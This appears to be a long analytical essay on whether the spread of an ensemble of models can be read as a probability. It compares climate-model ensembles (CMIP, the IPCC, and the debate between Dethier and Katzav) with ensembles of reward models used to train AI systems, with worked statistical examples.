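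Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, shows how much an ensemble can miss. Tebaldi and Knutti report a range of about 2.0 to 4.5°C across global models. Most studies that used observations with simpler models, or with many variants of one model, found a substantial probability of values above 4.5°C, perhaps up to 6°C or more. None of the models in the multi-model ensembles came close to that. Models can also be selected after they have run. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, discarded two models for its 2001 report because they warmed so much. Tebaldi and Knutti conclude that the ensemble range is probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

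If both premises are true, the share of models that project an outcome is no reason to assign it that probability. The 0.38 figure for western North America could still happen to be about right.

It is hard to design a better ensemble because it is hard to say what it should sample. Even when scientists vary the numerical settings of a single model, they can spread the variants evenly only with respect to some chosen quantity, as Knutti and colleagues note. Suppose climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 6°C. If every value is equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 4°C is 50%. But sensitivity is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the feedbacks that limit warming, and if every value of that strength is equally likely, the chance is 25%.

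Sampling different model structures is harder still. Parker notes that scientists would seemingly have to survey every algorithm that a computer could run. Jebeile and Crucifix consider a more manageable population: all combinations of existing components, such as one centre's ocean model with another's atmosphere model. Statisticians could sample that population systematically. However, good components often make a poor model when combined, and no rule fixed in advance can identify every bad combination, so scientists have to reject some by judgement. Jebeile and Crucifix therefore also describe an ensemble as a sample of modelling teams' judgements. This is closer to how centres build models, but it doesn't give statisticians a population with a known relation to the truth.

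### Why weather forecasters can use their spread

Weather forecasters also rely on ensembles, usually by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. Their models are imperfect too, but they can compare each forecast with what happened. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions 70% of the runs predicted rain for the next day, and it rained 600 times. The forecasters can then announce a 60% chance of rain whenever 70% of the runs predict it. This works without a theory of how the runs sample the atmosphere, as long as tomorrow is sufficiently like the recorded days.

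Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, argue that long-range climate projections cannot get this kind of correction. Centres replace their models long before the projected dates arrive, and greenhouse gas levels will by then be ones for which there are no precise observations. Even a system known to be reliable for the twentieth century would not have been shown to be reliable for the twenty-first. Tebaldi and Knutti add that waiting a century would not strictly provide a test either, since actual emissions will almost certainly differ from the scenario the modellers assumed.

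For this reason, Stainforth and colleagues call it misleading to weight models by how well they fit past observations and then present the results as probabilities for the real world. A model that gets the present badly wrong deserves less trust, but Knutti and colleagues found that how well a model simulated the present climate was only weakly related to how much change it projected. Many models pass the available tests and still disagree about the future.

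The lack of checks is less serious for some quantities than for others. Stainforth and colleagues accept that simpler calculations of the planet's energy balance support the projected distributions of global average temperature. Models dating back to the 1970s also predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well, according to a 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues that the philosopher Dethier cites in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023). This record is good evidence about global warming, but much weaker evidence about rainfall in a particular river basin in 2090.

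Climate scientists can also run a single model repeatedly from different starting conditions. Stainforth and colleagues did this 49 times and found that average winter rainfall around the Mediterranean over an eight-year period varied across a range of about 17%. With enough runs, the frequencies of the results do give probabilities for that model's climate, but these probabilities don't include the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

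### A statistical model in place of a random sample

The most direct reply to the sampling objection is that statistics does not require anyone to have drawn a sample. In Dethier (2022), in *When is an ensemble like a sample?*, the example is a pendulum, whose swing reveals the strength of gravity and hence the distance to the centre of the Earth. Several measurements at one place might follow

$$Y_i = r + e_i,$$

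where $r$ is the true distance and $e_i$ is a random error. Nobody draws these measurements from an actual population. The equation works if the errors behave as though someone had, and fails if, for instance, the experimenter took the measurements at different places.

Dethier holds that a statistical inference is justified by an accurate enough account of how likely the data would be for different values of the target. Random sampling makes such an account easy to defend, but scientists can have other grounds for it. An unrepresentative ensemble can still support probabilities if scientists know how it is unrepresentative. Dethier can therefore accept that models must behave like draws from a suitable population, but on this view they can do so without having been drawn at random.

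Whether the spread can be read as a probability depends on the choice of statistical model, and climate scientists have mainly used two. The first treats each climate model as the truth plus an independent error, so averaging more models removes more of the error. If the models have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $N$ models has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

James Annan and Julia Hargreaves defend the second view, which treats the truth as one more draw from the population that produced the models, "statistically indistinguishable" from any of them. Adding models gives a better estimate of the population's centre, but the truth can still lie as far from that centre as a typical model does. If the population has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the truth around the mean of $N$ models is $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$, which never falls below $\sigma$.

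Suppose 16 models project an average warming of 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C, and assume bell-shaped distributions with that standard deviation known.

| | Truth plus independent error | Truth as one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for the true warming | 0.20°C | 0.82°C |
| 95% range | 2.6 to 3.4°C | 1.4 to 4.6°C |
| Probability of more than 4°C | Less than one in a million | 11% |

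The available evidence counts against the first assumption. Knutti and colleagues averaged simulated present-day temperatures over more and more models and compared the averages with observations. Independent errors would have cancelled almost completely, but the error of the average levelled off at more than half its initial size. Models share code and ancestry, so some of their errors are the same.

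The second assumption can also be tested. If 19 models and the truth are 20 draws from one population, the truth is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it should lie above all the models 5% of the time and below them all 5% of the time. Scientists can take many quantities they have already measured and count how often the observed value falls outside the models' range. According to Dethier, such studies indicate that the truth behaves roughly like another member of the ensemble.

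Dethier's main example is fingerprinting, the method scientists use to work out how much of past warming each cause produced. Different causes leave different patterns. The planet as a whole has warmed, for instance, while the upper atmosphere has cooled. Scientists describe the observed pattern $Y$ as a weighted sum,

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \dots,$$

where each $X$ is the pattern that one cause would produce, and each $\beta$ measures how much that cause contributed. The patterns come from climate models, so they contain errors. Ordinary regression ignores these errors and tends to underestimate the contributions. A more careful method replaces each pattern with a distribution based on the spread of an ensemble. Hannart and colleagues compared their version of it with simpler methods on data with known properties, and it was generally more accurate, in some cases by a large margin.

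This shows that the spread of an ensemble of opportunity can improve an estimate. The alternative here was to treat the average pattern as exactly right, which assumes a spread of zero, so even a rough estimate of the uncertainty could help. Dethier acknowledges that ensembles may be unusually well suited to fingerprinting. A more serious concession, which Annan and Hargreaves also make, is that scientists chose the statistical model by comparing climate models with the present climate, and the truth could relate differently to the models once the climate has changed. The sampling objection therefore doesn't rule out statistics altogether, but anyone who wants a probability for 2090 still has to bridge the gap that Stainforth and colleagues describe.

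### Reading models as showing what is possible

Some philosophers, notably Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav, would rather give up the probabilities. They propose that a model's projection usually shows only that something could happen, not how likely it is. To be useful, "could happen" must mean more than that nobody has ruled the event out. Betz calls a projection possible if it is consistent with everything we know. Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* finds this too demanding, because no study can check a projection against all relevant knowledge. Katzav instead requires that nobody knows the projection to be false, and that it is consistent with knowledge that is at least approximately right about the basic circumstances and mechanisms.

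In the formal version of this view, each outcome has a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully possible. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1, and the possibility of "A or B" is simply the larger of the two:

$$\Pi(A \cup B) = \max\big(\Pi(A),\, \Pi(B)\big).$$

Suppose three adequate models project 3°C of warming and one projects 2°C. Counting models gives 3°C a probability of 0.75, and adding ten more that agree with the majority raises it to 0.93. On the possibility reading, both outcomes are fully possible with or without the extra ten, so including many similar models can't make anyone overconfident.

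The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, illustrates why Katzav prefers this. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the amount that, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. This flaw would clearly affect projections substantially, but no theory or data showed how. Almost no model would have projected a collapse under realistic conditions, so simply counting the models that did would have put the probability close to zero.

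Dethier's 2023 paper makes three objections to the possibility reading. The first is that the reading's supporters haven't given a good enough reason to adopt it in general. All scientific models contain false assumptions, and many are informative anyway. Astronomers, for example, calculate the speeds of planets by treating them as points with no size. An ensemble's probabilities may be distorted, but the alternative might be to rely on a single model, which amounts to giving its projection a probability of 1.

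The second objection is that the view conflicts with successful science. If climate models only show what is possible, then the patterns in a fingerprinting study are only possible patterns, and the study can only show how much people might have contributed to warming. Scientists draw much firmer conclusions and use the results to forecast future warming. It would be odd to accept probabilities for those forecasts but reject them for forecasts taken directly from the models.

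The third objection is about extreme outcomes. Even if models were random draws from the right distribution, scientists would need 14 of them to have an even chance of including at least one result from the most extreme 5%, since $1-0.95^{14}$ is about 0.51. Real ensembles have often covered the extremes less well than random draws would. Someone who reads probabilities from the ensemble can widen the distribution to correct for this, whereas a list of the models' projections leaves the extremes out.

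Katzav replies to the first objection by saying that false assumptions in the models are only part of the problem. Scientists would usually have to rely on the models themselves to learn how a known flaw affects a projection, because models are their main tool for making quantitative judgements about the climate. The resulting probabilities may therefore be wrong by an amount that nobody can estimate. Katzav does not think it is enough to call them the best available when important policies depend on them and the uncertainty can be expressed another way.

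Katzav points out that scientists can add extreme possibilities from outside the ensemble and mark some as only partly established. A supervolcanic eruption before 2100 has a low probability because such eruptions are known to be rare, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether the sudden collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could contribute substantially to sea level rise this century. Giving both a probability of 1% would hide that difference. Katzav also rejects treating the truth as one more draw from the same distribution as the models when they share a serious flaw, as they do with the Atlantic circulation.

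Katzav's argument is more convincing for the Atlantic circulation, where the flaw is large and its effect is unknown. Dethier's is more convincing for fingerprinting, because scientists have tested the use of the spread there and found that it helps. The two positions are partly compatible, since Dethier allows that the possibility reading may be preferable in some cases, and Katzav claims only that it is typically the right one for projections. The drawback of the possibility reading is that decisions often need more than a list of possible outcomes. An engineer who hears that both one metre and two metres of sea-level rise are possible still doesn't know whether the second metre of sea wall is worth building.

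### What the IPCC did

The IPCC had to publish figures while this debate continued. Its 2001 report often gave the models' average and standard deviation. According to IISD (2010), a policy institute that covers international negotiations, the panel's reports up to 2010 had evaluated models but avoided weighting or ranking them. In January 2010 the panel held an expert meeting in Boulder, Colorado, on how to combine the models' results.

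The Fifth Assessment Report, published in 2013, called the spread of models a "simple, but crude, measure of uncertainty" for near-term projections. For many quantities, it described the range covering the middle 90% of the models only as "likely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at least 66%. This left up to 34% for outcomes outside the range, instead of the 10% that reading the spread as a probability would give. If the distribution were bell-shaped and the probability exactly 66%, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 times as large as under that reading.

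This adjustment was based on expert judgement, and it responds to the worry that ensembles are too narrow. Katzav objects that the centre of the range still depends on where the models agree, and that the report gives no probabilities for anything beyond the range. For a high-emissions scenario, for example, the report gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. According to the report, the collapse of ice sheets resting on the seabed could add some tenths of a metre, but the probability of this couldn't be estimated precisely.

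Le Cozannet and colleagues later converted this projection into degrees of possibility. They gave every value between 0.52 and 0.98 metres a possibility of 1, and values outside that range at most 0.34, the probability the IPCC had left for them. They took upper limits of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres from other studies. Katzav objects that this brings back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. An event with a 34% chance is also a full possibility, and planners couldn't ignore it.

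The models behind the Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, disagreed more about climate sensitivity than those behind the Fifth. Jebeile and Barberousse (2021), in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, give the range as 2.1 to 4.7°C for the Fifth report and 1.8 to 5.6°C for the Sixth. Some of the newer models had high sensitivities and reproduced recent warming relatively poorly. Treating the ensemble as a sample would have raised projections of global warming.

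The IPCC instead estimated climate sensitivity from studies of individual processes, temperature records since industrialisation, traces of ancient climates, and relationships between observable quantities and future warming. It used this estimate to constrain projections of global temperature and gave the hot models less weight. For some other quantities, including rainfall, it kept the earlier practice of calling the models' 90% range "likely".

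Earlier ensembles had too few models at the extremes, but Dethier notes that this seems to have reversed in recent years. If so, widening the range again would have made the temperature projections worse, which suggests that no fixed correction to the spread is safe. The IPCC could correct for models that projected too much warming because it had evidence about warming from outside the ensemble.

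Katzav is not convinced that this solves the problem. A model that reproduces recent temperatures well may not be better at projecting regional rainfall, and giving extreme models less weight is risky if ensembles tend to miss extremes. To interpret the other evidence, scientists also have to choose a starting distribution for climate sensitivity, and they may have overlooked hypotheses that explain the same data. These are reasonable doubts about the precision of the new estimate, but comparing the models with ancient climates and measured temperatures can reveal errors that counting the models cannot.

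### Why convergence need not mean less uncertainty

Climate models have improved a great deal since the 1970s, yet the range of their projections has hardly narrowed. Jebeile and Barberousse argue that this is not a sign of failure. Modellers keep adding processes that earlier models left out, and they often understand the new ones less well than the old. Suppose that three models all ignore thawing permafrost and project warming of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1°C. Their builders then add permafrost in three different ways, and the projections become 3.0, 3.4 and 4.1°C. The spread has grown from 0.2 to 1.1°C because it now reflects uncertainty about permafrost that already existed but was missing from the earlier projections.

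A narrow spread can also arise from errors that cancel. Tebaldi and Knutti note that models differ less in the total effect of aerosols, the fine particles that mostly cool the planet, than in the separate effects that make up the total. Similarly, one model might reproduce past warming by combining 1.4°C of warming from greenhouse gases with 0.6°C of cooling from aerosols, and another by combining 1.0°C with 0.2°C. Both would match an observed rise of 0.8°C. If the air becomes cleaner while greenhouse gases keep rising, the two models' projections will diverge.

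Modellers may also cause convergence themselves by being drawn towards the consensus, as Knutti has suggested, although this is hard to confirm. A team will probably search for a mistake until it finds one if its model projects 7°C, but it has little reason to look if the model projects 3°C. The weighting method of Giorgi and Mearns adds to the problem because it gives more weight to models whose projections are close to the others. After critics objected that agreement might come from "inbreeding" among models, Giorgi began revising the method to remove that part of the weight.

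Jebeile and Barberousse borrow an analogy from the climate scientist Gab Abramowitz to show why a wider spread can be better. In it, people climb towards a hidden summit and average their positions to estimate where it is. Three climbers who stop 60, 80 and 100 metres east of the summit are all fairly close, but their average position is 80 metres off. Four climbers who stop 200 and 50 metres west and 100 and 150 metres east are further away on average, but their average position is exactly right. Jebeile and Barberousse conclude that independence matters more than convergence for an accurate average. However, they would treat a large increase in spread as a sign that something had gone wrong. An important limit of the analogy is that climate scientists can't see whether their models surround the truth or all fall on one side of it.

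Philosophers disagree about how much can be inferred from agreement among climate models. Parker doubts that agreement guarantees much, because all the models are imperfect and they are hardly a random collection of independent ones. Parker compares them to a jury, whose unanimous verdict means less if the jurors have copied one another. Elisabeth Lloyd is more optimistic, arguing that agreement among models with different assumptions, together with varied evidence for those assumptions, supports the causal mechanism the models share.

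On Eric Winsberg's account, the optimism is reasonable if the models differ in ways that rule out other explanations for their agreement. Suppose twenty models project a drier Mediterranean, and someone suspects this is only because their grids are too coarse to represent its mountains. A fine-grid model that gives the same result is good evidence against that suspicion, but another twenty coarse-grid models would be no evidence against it, because they would have the same limitation.

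## What a reward model ensemble is a sample of

Unlike climate scientists, developers of reward models can train another ensemble member whenever they can afford it, and they decide exactly how it will differ from the others. Their ensembles can therefore be true random samples. Whether the spread can be interpreted as a probability then depends on which population the members come from and how that population relates to what people want.

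### Random seeds and training runs

Members that differ only in their random seeds are independent draws from the models that the training procedure could have produced from those data, so ordinary statistics applies to them. The five scores from the earlier example (1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 0.4) have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so the standard error of the mean is $0.38/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.17. If such scores follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the average over all possible seeds runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. The interval is valid for that average, but the score that people's preferences would justify could lie well outside it.

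Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, show what is missing. If $D$ is the dataset, $\gamma$ the seed and $f$ the resulting prediction, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[f]\big).$$

The first term is the variation between runs on the same data, and the second is the variation that different data would have caused. A seed ensemble estimates only the first. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from a known curve and trained ten networks on each. The spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble was smaller than the total variance. Neither term includes bias, the error that remains after averaging over every dataset and seed.

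Banerjee and colleagues used the ten heads on a frozen network described earlier to measure how much reward models trained on the same data disagree. The table gives the variance of the raw scores for the preferred output, and the variance of the difference in score between the preferred and rejected outputs, which constant offsets can't affect.

| Benchmark prompts | Raw score, median | Difference, median | Difference, mean |
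|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.53 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A variance of 1.38 is a standard deviation of 1.17 points. If the heads score one chat answer a point higher than another on average, a head one standard deviation below the average predicts that 46% of people will prefer it, and a head one standard deviation above predicts 90%. The heads disagree much less on a typical reasoning prompt, where the same calculation gives 71% and 75%.

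The low figure for reasoning doesn't show that the heads are good at judging it. Each head only weights the features that the shared network computes. If the network computes nearly the same features for a correct solution and for one with a small mistake, every head will score the two almost equally, and the variance will be close to zero.

The spread also depends on when training stopped. Each head is a logistic regression on the same 2,048 features. Its loss has a single minimum unless some weighting of the features predicts every training comparison correctly, so fully trained heads would normally be identical. Banerjee and colleagues trained one head for a full pass through the data, then added nine more and trained all ten for another half pass. The differences between the heads therefore come largely from their starting weights and unfinished training.

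Banerjee and colleagues assume that a reward estimate equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise, and they estimate the size of the noise from the ensemble. This resembles the assumption in climate science that each model equals the truth plus an independent error. If their assumption were correct, averaging enough heads would recover the true reward. But averaging more heads on the same frozen network would at most recover the best fit to the comparisons they were all trained on.

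### Resampling the comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained each ensemble member on its own resample of the data. This resampling, called the bootstrap, approximates how much the result would have varied if the developer had collected different comparisons from the same source. That variation is closer to estimation uncertainty than the variation between seeds is.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the bootstrap to partly defend seed ensembles. They prove that, with enough data and a correct model, the bootstrap gives the same epistemic uncertainty as a full Bayesian calculation. They then divide the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to seeds. To do this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained ten networks on each of ten copies of the data. In each copy they gave every example a random weight instead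 of dropping some examples, which partly addresses Coste and colleagues' concern about ensemble members that see less data.

The resampling part was 0.21 times as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 0.42 times on news articles, 0.50 times on the larger image collection ImageNet and 0.55 times on photographs of skin lesions. An ordinary seed ensemble captured between 83% and 94% of the seed part, which by these figures would be roughly 55 to 80% of the combined estimate. Jain and Bates conclude that seed ensembles work because they capture the larger part.

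This defence is weaker than it looks, because the theorem assumes that one setting of the parameters is exactly right and that enough data will identify it. Under those conditions, every run that found the best fit would return the same model, and the seeds would add no spread. In fact the seeds contribute most of the spread, which suggests that real networks are far from meeting those conditions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions can be unrealistic for neural networks, and none of their four tasks involved preferences. Jiménez and colleagues found that even resampled ensembles underestimated the total variance, and they recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

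The developer's choice of what to resample also matters with preference data. Suppose 40 contractors each judge 1,250 pairs that differ in politeness, and the share of polite answers they choose varies between contractors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average estimates the share in the wider population with a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.03. Resampling the 50,000 individual comparisons would give about 0.002, because it treats every comparison as if a different person had made it. Resampling whole contractors would give roughly the right standard error, but only for the population the company hired from.

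### Reward models that already exist

A developer who downloads twenty published reward models has an ensemble of opportunity, like the climate models in CMIP. Laboratories publish models they consider good, and many of these models start from the same few base models. Picking some of the twenty at random doesn't produce a random sample of a larger population, since nobody drew the twenty from one.

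Such collections are more varied, but variety alone may not help. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) took 137 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, grouped them by accuracy, and randomly formed ensembles of four from each group. These ensembles mixed architectures, but on unfamiliar images they did no better than expected of a single model with the same accuracy on familiar images.

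### The Bayesian reading

The best case for reading the spread as a probability treats the members as draws from a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible parameters $w$ of the model, and uses the data $D$ to update it to a posterior $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction averages over everything the posterior still allows:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

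If 80% of many posterior draws scored output 1 above output 2, the probability that output 1 has the higher reward would be about 0.8, given the prior and the data. These draws are a sample of hypotheses about the reward, which is what the developer wants to sample.

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles, in which neural networks train on the same data from different seeds. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) notes that they gave no Bayesian justification and supplies one by treating the members as equally weighted points at separate peaks of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov make a stronger case for the Bayesian interpretation in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). Many very different parameter settings of a large network fit the data well. Conventional approximations often describe the area around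 only one of these settings, while ensemble members tend to reach several. In Wilson and Izmailov's experiments, deep ensembles came closer to the true Bayesian prediction than standard Bayesian methods did.

However, Wilson and Izmailov were mainly interested in the average prediction, which they point out can be accurate without samples from the posterior. Reading the spread as a probability does require something close to posterior samples. The posterior weights each region by its probability given the data and the prior, whereas a seed ensemble weights it by how often training ends there. These weights could be quite different.

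Developers can also calculate a posterior directly for a small part of the model, usually the last layer. In the version that *RewardUQ* describes, a frozen network turns each output into a list of features $z$, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$. The prior on $\theta$ is a bell curve with variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. The posterior is approximately another bell curve, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

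$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

The weight $w_i$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two scores are equal, and $u$ is the standard deviation of the reward.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and the outputs in each of 1,000 closely matched pairs differ by one unit of length, but either both cite sources or neither does. The entry of $H$ for length is about $1 + 1000 \times 0.25 = 251$, so the standard deviation of the weight on length falls from 1 to 0.06. The standard deviation of the weight on citing sources stays at 1. An answer that cites sources therefore gets a high uncertainty, which is sensible because no comparison has tested that feature. But the standard deviation of 1 comes entirely from the prior. It would be 0.1 if $\lambda$ were 100, and 10 if $\lambda$ were 0.01. The method also can't represent uncertainty about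 anything that the frozen features leave out.

*RewardUQ* compared a simplified form of this method, which leaves out the weights $w_i$ to save computation, with ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters and dropout. The score it used favours confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small-network heads beat it after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Methods with frozen features did much better when they started from a network already tuned as a reward model.

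A posterior gives sound probabilities if the prior gives some weight to the right reward function, the assumed formula for how people choose is correct, and the ensemble's members cover the whole posterior. There is evidence that seed ensembles don't cover the whole posterior, and the formula is doubtful whenever raters disagree.

### Do different seeds explore the posterior?

Abe and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by comparing familiar photographs with unfamiliar ones. They split an ensemble's total uncertainty into the variance between members and the members' average uncertainty. A true posterior should show more variance on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when the members' average uncertainty is the same for both. They confirmed this in a case where they could compute the posterior exactly.

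Deep ensembles did not behave this way. Their variance was higher on unfamiliar images overall, but only because each member's own predictions were less certain. At any given level of individual uncertainty, the variance was almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar images. If this holds for reward models, much of the spread on new outputs would follow from how close together each member scores them, which a developer could learn from one model.

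Abe and colleagues also asked whether disagreement provides information that a single larger model would not. Four ResNet-18 networks together were about as accurate as one network four times as wide. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and about 0.77 on unfamiliar ones. On average, the ensemble's improvement equals the variance between its members, so the variance seems to indicate where a larger model would do better. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve accuracy, but advise against interpreting the members as true posterior samples.

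Later theory supports them. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a simplified neural network that computes $D$ random features of its input and trains only the weights on those features. They prove that when there are more features than data points, the average of infinitely many such networks is the same as one infinitely wide network. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network.

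In the special case where the random features are Gaussian, this variance is proportional to a proper Bayesian posterior variance. But with $N$ data points and $D$ features, it is also proportional to $1/(D-N-1)$. With 1,000 data points, increasing the width from 2,000 features to 11,000 would reduce the variance to a tenth without any new data. So even in this case, the variance can show only which inputs are more uncertain than others. With more realistic features, Dern and colleagues found that the variance and the Bayesian uncertainty could have quite different patterns.

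Other work points to the same dependence on size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that disagreement between the averages of several ensembles vanishes as each ensemble grows, and argues that large single networks may behave similarly. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that independently trained members learned very similar functions and kept agreeing on shifted data, where their errors grew.

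Jain and Bates's more favourable results don't contradict this, because a seed ensemble can account for most of the variance under resampling and still assign too little extra uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and reward models that start from different pretraining runs disagree more. Even so, given this evidence, anyone who treats the share of members that prefer an output as a posterior probability should have to justify doing so.

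### A posterior can narrow around a wrong answer

Even perfect samples from the posterior can mislead. Wilson and Izmailov note that if the truth is not among the hypotheses, more data will make the posterior contract around a wrong solution. The truth is missing in this way when a reward model fits one reward function to people who want different things.

Suppose a developer assumes that the reward is $\theta$ times an answer's length, and that every training pair differs by one unit of length. For 60% of raters the right value of $\theta$ is 2, and for the other 40% it is −2. Each comparison comes from a rater chosen at random. The longer answer then wins a share of

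$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-2) = 0.576$$

of the comparisons. The one value of $\theta$ that predicts this share is 0.31. Starting from a broad prior, the posterior settles there, with a standard deviation of about $2.02/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ comparisons. The table shows the posterior and its prediction for a new kind of pair, in which one answer is five units longer.

| Comparisons | Posterior for $\theta$ (mean and standard deviation) | 95% range for the share who prefer the much longer answer |
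|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 39% to 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 79% to 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31 ± 0.002 | 82% to 83% |

The true share is 60%, because nearly every rater chooses by their own taste when the lengths differ this much. The range includes the true share after 100 comparisons but excludes it after 10,000. With more comparisons, an ensemble of posterior samples would agree more closely on a prediction that is off by more than 20 percentage points.

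This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other and never tests whether any single value of $\theta$ could have produced the data. Each comparison favours the values that best predict the overall vote, and these effects multiply. The value 2 is exactly right for most raters, but 100 comparisons would typically make it about five trillion times less probable relative to 0.31.

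A more flexible reward function would not fix this. If the developer collected one-unit comparisons at every length, each step would still have to add 0.31 to the reward, so five steps would add 1.54, but a 60% share requires a difference of 0.41. The faulty assumption is that one reward function explains everyone's choices. A model with two groups of raters could represent the truth, but to find it the developer would need to know who made each choice, or to collect pairs that differ in length by various amounts.

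### Ensembles designed to disagree

A developer can train the members to differ instead of training them all the same way. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn train several heads that must all fit the labelled data. They also give the heads unlabelled inputs of a new kind, with a penalty that pushes their predictions on those inputs towards statistical independence. They then use a few labels on the new inputs to choose which head to keep.

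This could help with the underspecified training pairs described earlier, where the longer answer is always more accurate and every member may learn to reward length. If the unlabelled pairs include short accurate answers alongside long inaccurate ones, the penalty could lead one head to reward length and another to reward accuracy, and their disagreement would reveal the problem. But Dern and colleagues mention several studies in which encouraging diversity, for example by resampling the data, made deep ensembles worse. Lee, Yao and Finn limit this risk by encouraging disagreement only on the unlabelled inputs.

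Climate scientists do something similar when they vary the uncertain parameters of one model. In 2005 the project climateprediction.net, which ran a climate model on volunteers' home computers, reported versions with climate sensitivities from below 2°C to above 11°C, a far wider range than that of the models research centres had built separately. The share of versions above 8°C was not the probability that the real sensitivity is that high, because it depended on which parameter values the scientists chose to try.

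The same objection applies to reward models trained to disagree, because the developer chooses the number of heads and the strength of the penalty on agreement, and both affect the spread. It also applies to milder ways of keeping members different. The head ensembles in *RewardUQ*, for instance, use a loss term that holds each head near its random starting weights, and a larger coefficient on that term preserves more disagreement. If two heads disagree about a pair of answers because one of them rewards length, this is no reason to give each answer a probability of 0.5 of being better, and adding a third head that also rewards length would not raise the longer answer's probability to two-thirds.

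It makes more sense to treat these heads as a list of possibilities, much as Katzav treats climate projections. Each head is one way of scoring answers that fits the comparisons so far. Someone still has to check that the list is reasonable, because a head might fit the data by counting commas, and we know people don't choose answers that way. The list may also leave out the rule people actually follow.

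The developer can assign probabilities to the possibilities once there is evidence to compare them. Suppose the length head predicts that 10% of people will prefer a short accurate answer to a long inaccurate one, and the accuracy head predicts 90%. If five people judge such pairs and all choose the accurate answer, the odds in favour of the accuracy head rise by a factor of $9^5$, or about 59,000, so the developer's starting probabilities hardly matter. If hundreds of people judge the pairs and split evenly, neither head is right, and the developer needs a new hypothesis.

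## Dependence between models and the effective number of members

An extra ensemble member helps only if it makes different mistakes from the existing members. If five reward models all overrate long answers by the same amount, averaging them removes none of that error. Climate scientists ran into this problem because they read the same literature, borrow each other's code and check their models against the same observations. They have tried several ways of measuring how much their models duplicate one another, and AI researchers have recently begun to study the same question in language models.

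### Agreement and dependence

Suppose two reward models each predict the majority's choice correctly on 90% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of pairs, made up of 81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong. Two models that are each right on only 60% of pairs, again with independent mistakes, agree on 52%. The more accurate models agree far more often, even though neither pair of models shares more mistakes than chance would produce.

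*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about climate models, which should resemble each other because they should all resemble the real climate. Where observations settle how a process works, every model should represent it the same way. Independence is desirable only where the observations leave room for error. So two models can agree a great deal without being dependent. They are dependent if an error in one makes the same error in the other more likely.

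### Family trees of climate models

One way to look for dependence is to trace where the models came from. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models, focusing on their atmosphere code. The three largest families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from half in CMIP3. Families grow partly because their code is easy to obtain. The largest one descends from an American model with public code, while several models with private code have hardly any relatives outside their own centre.

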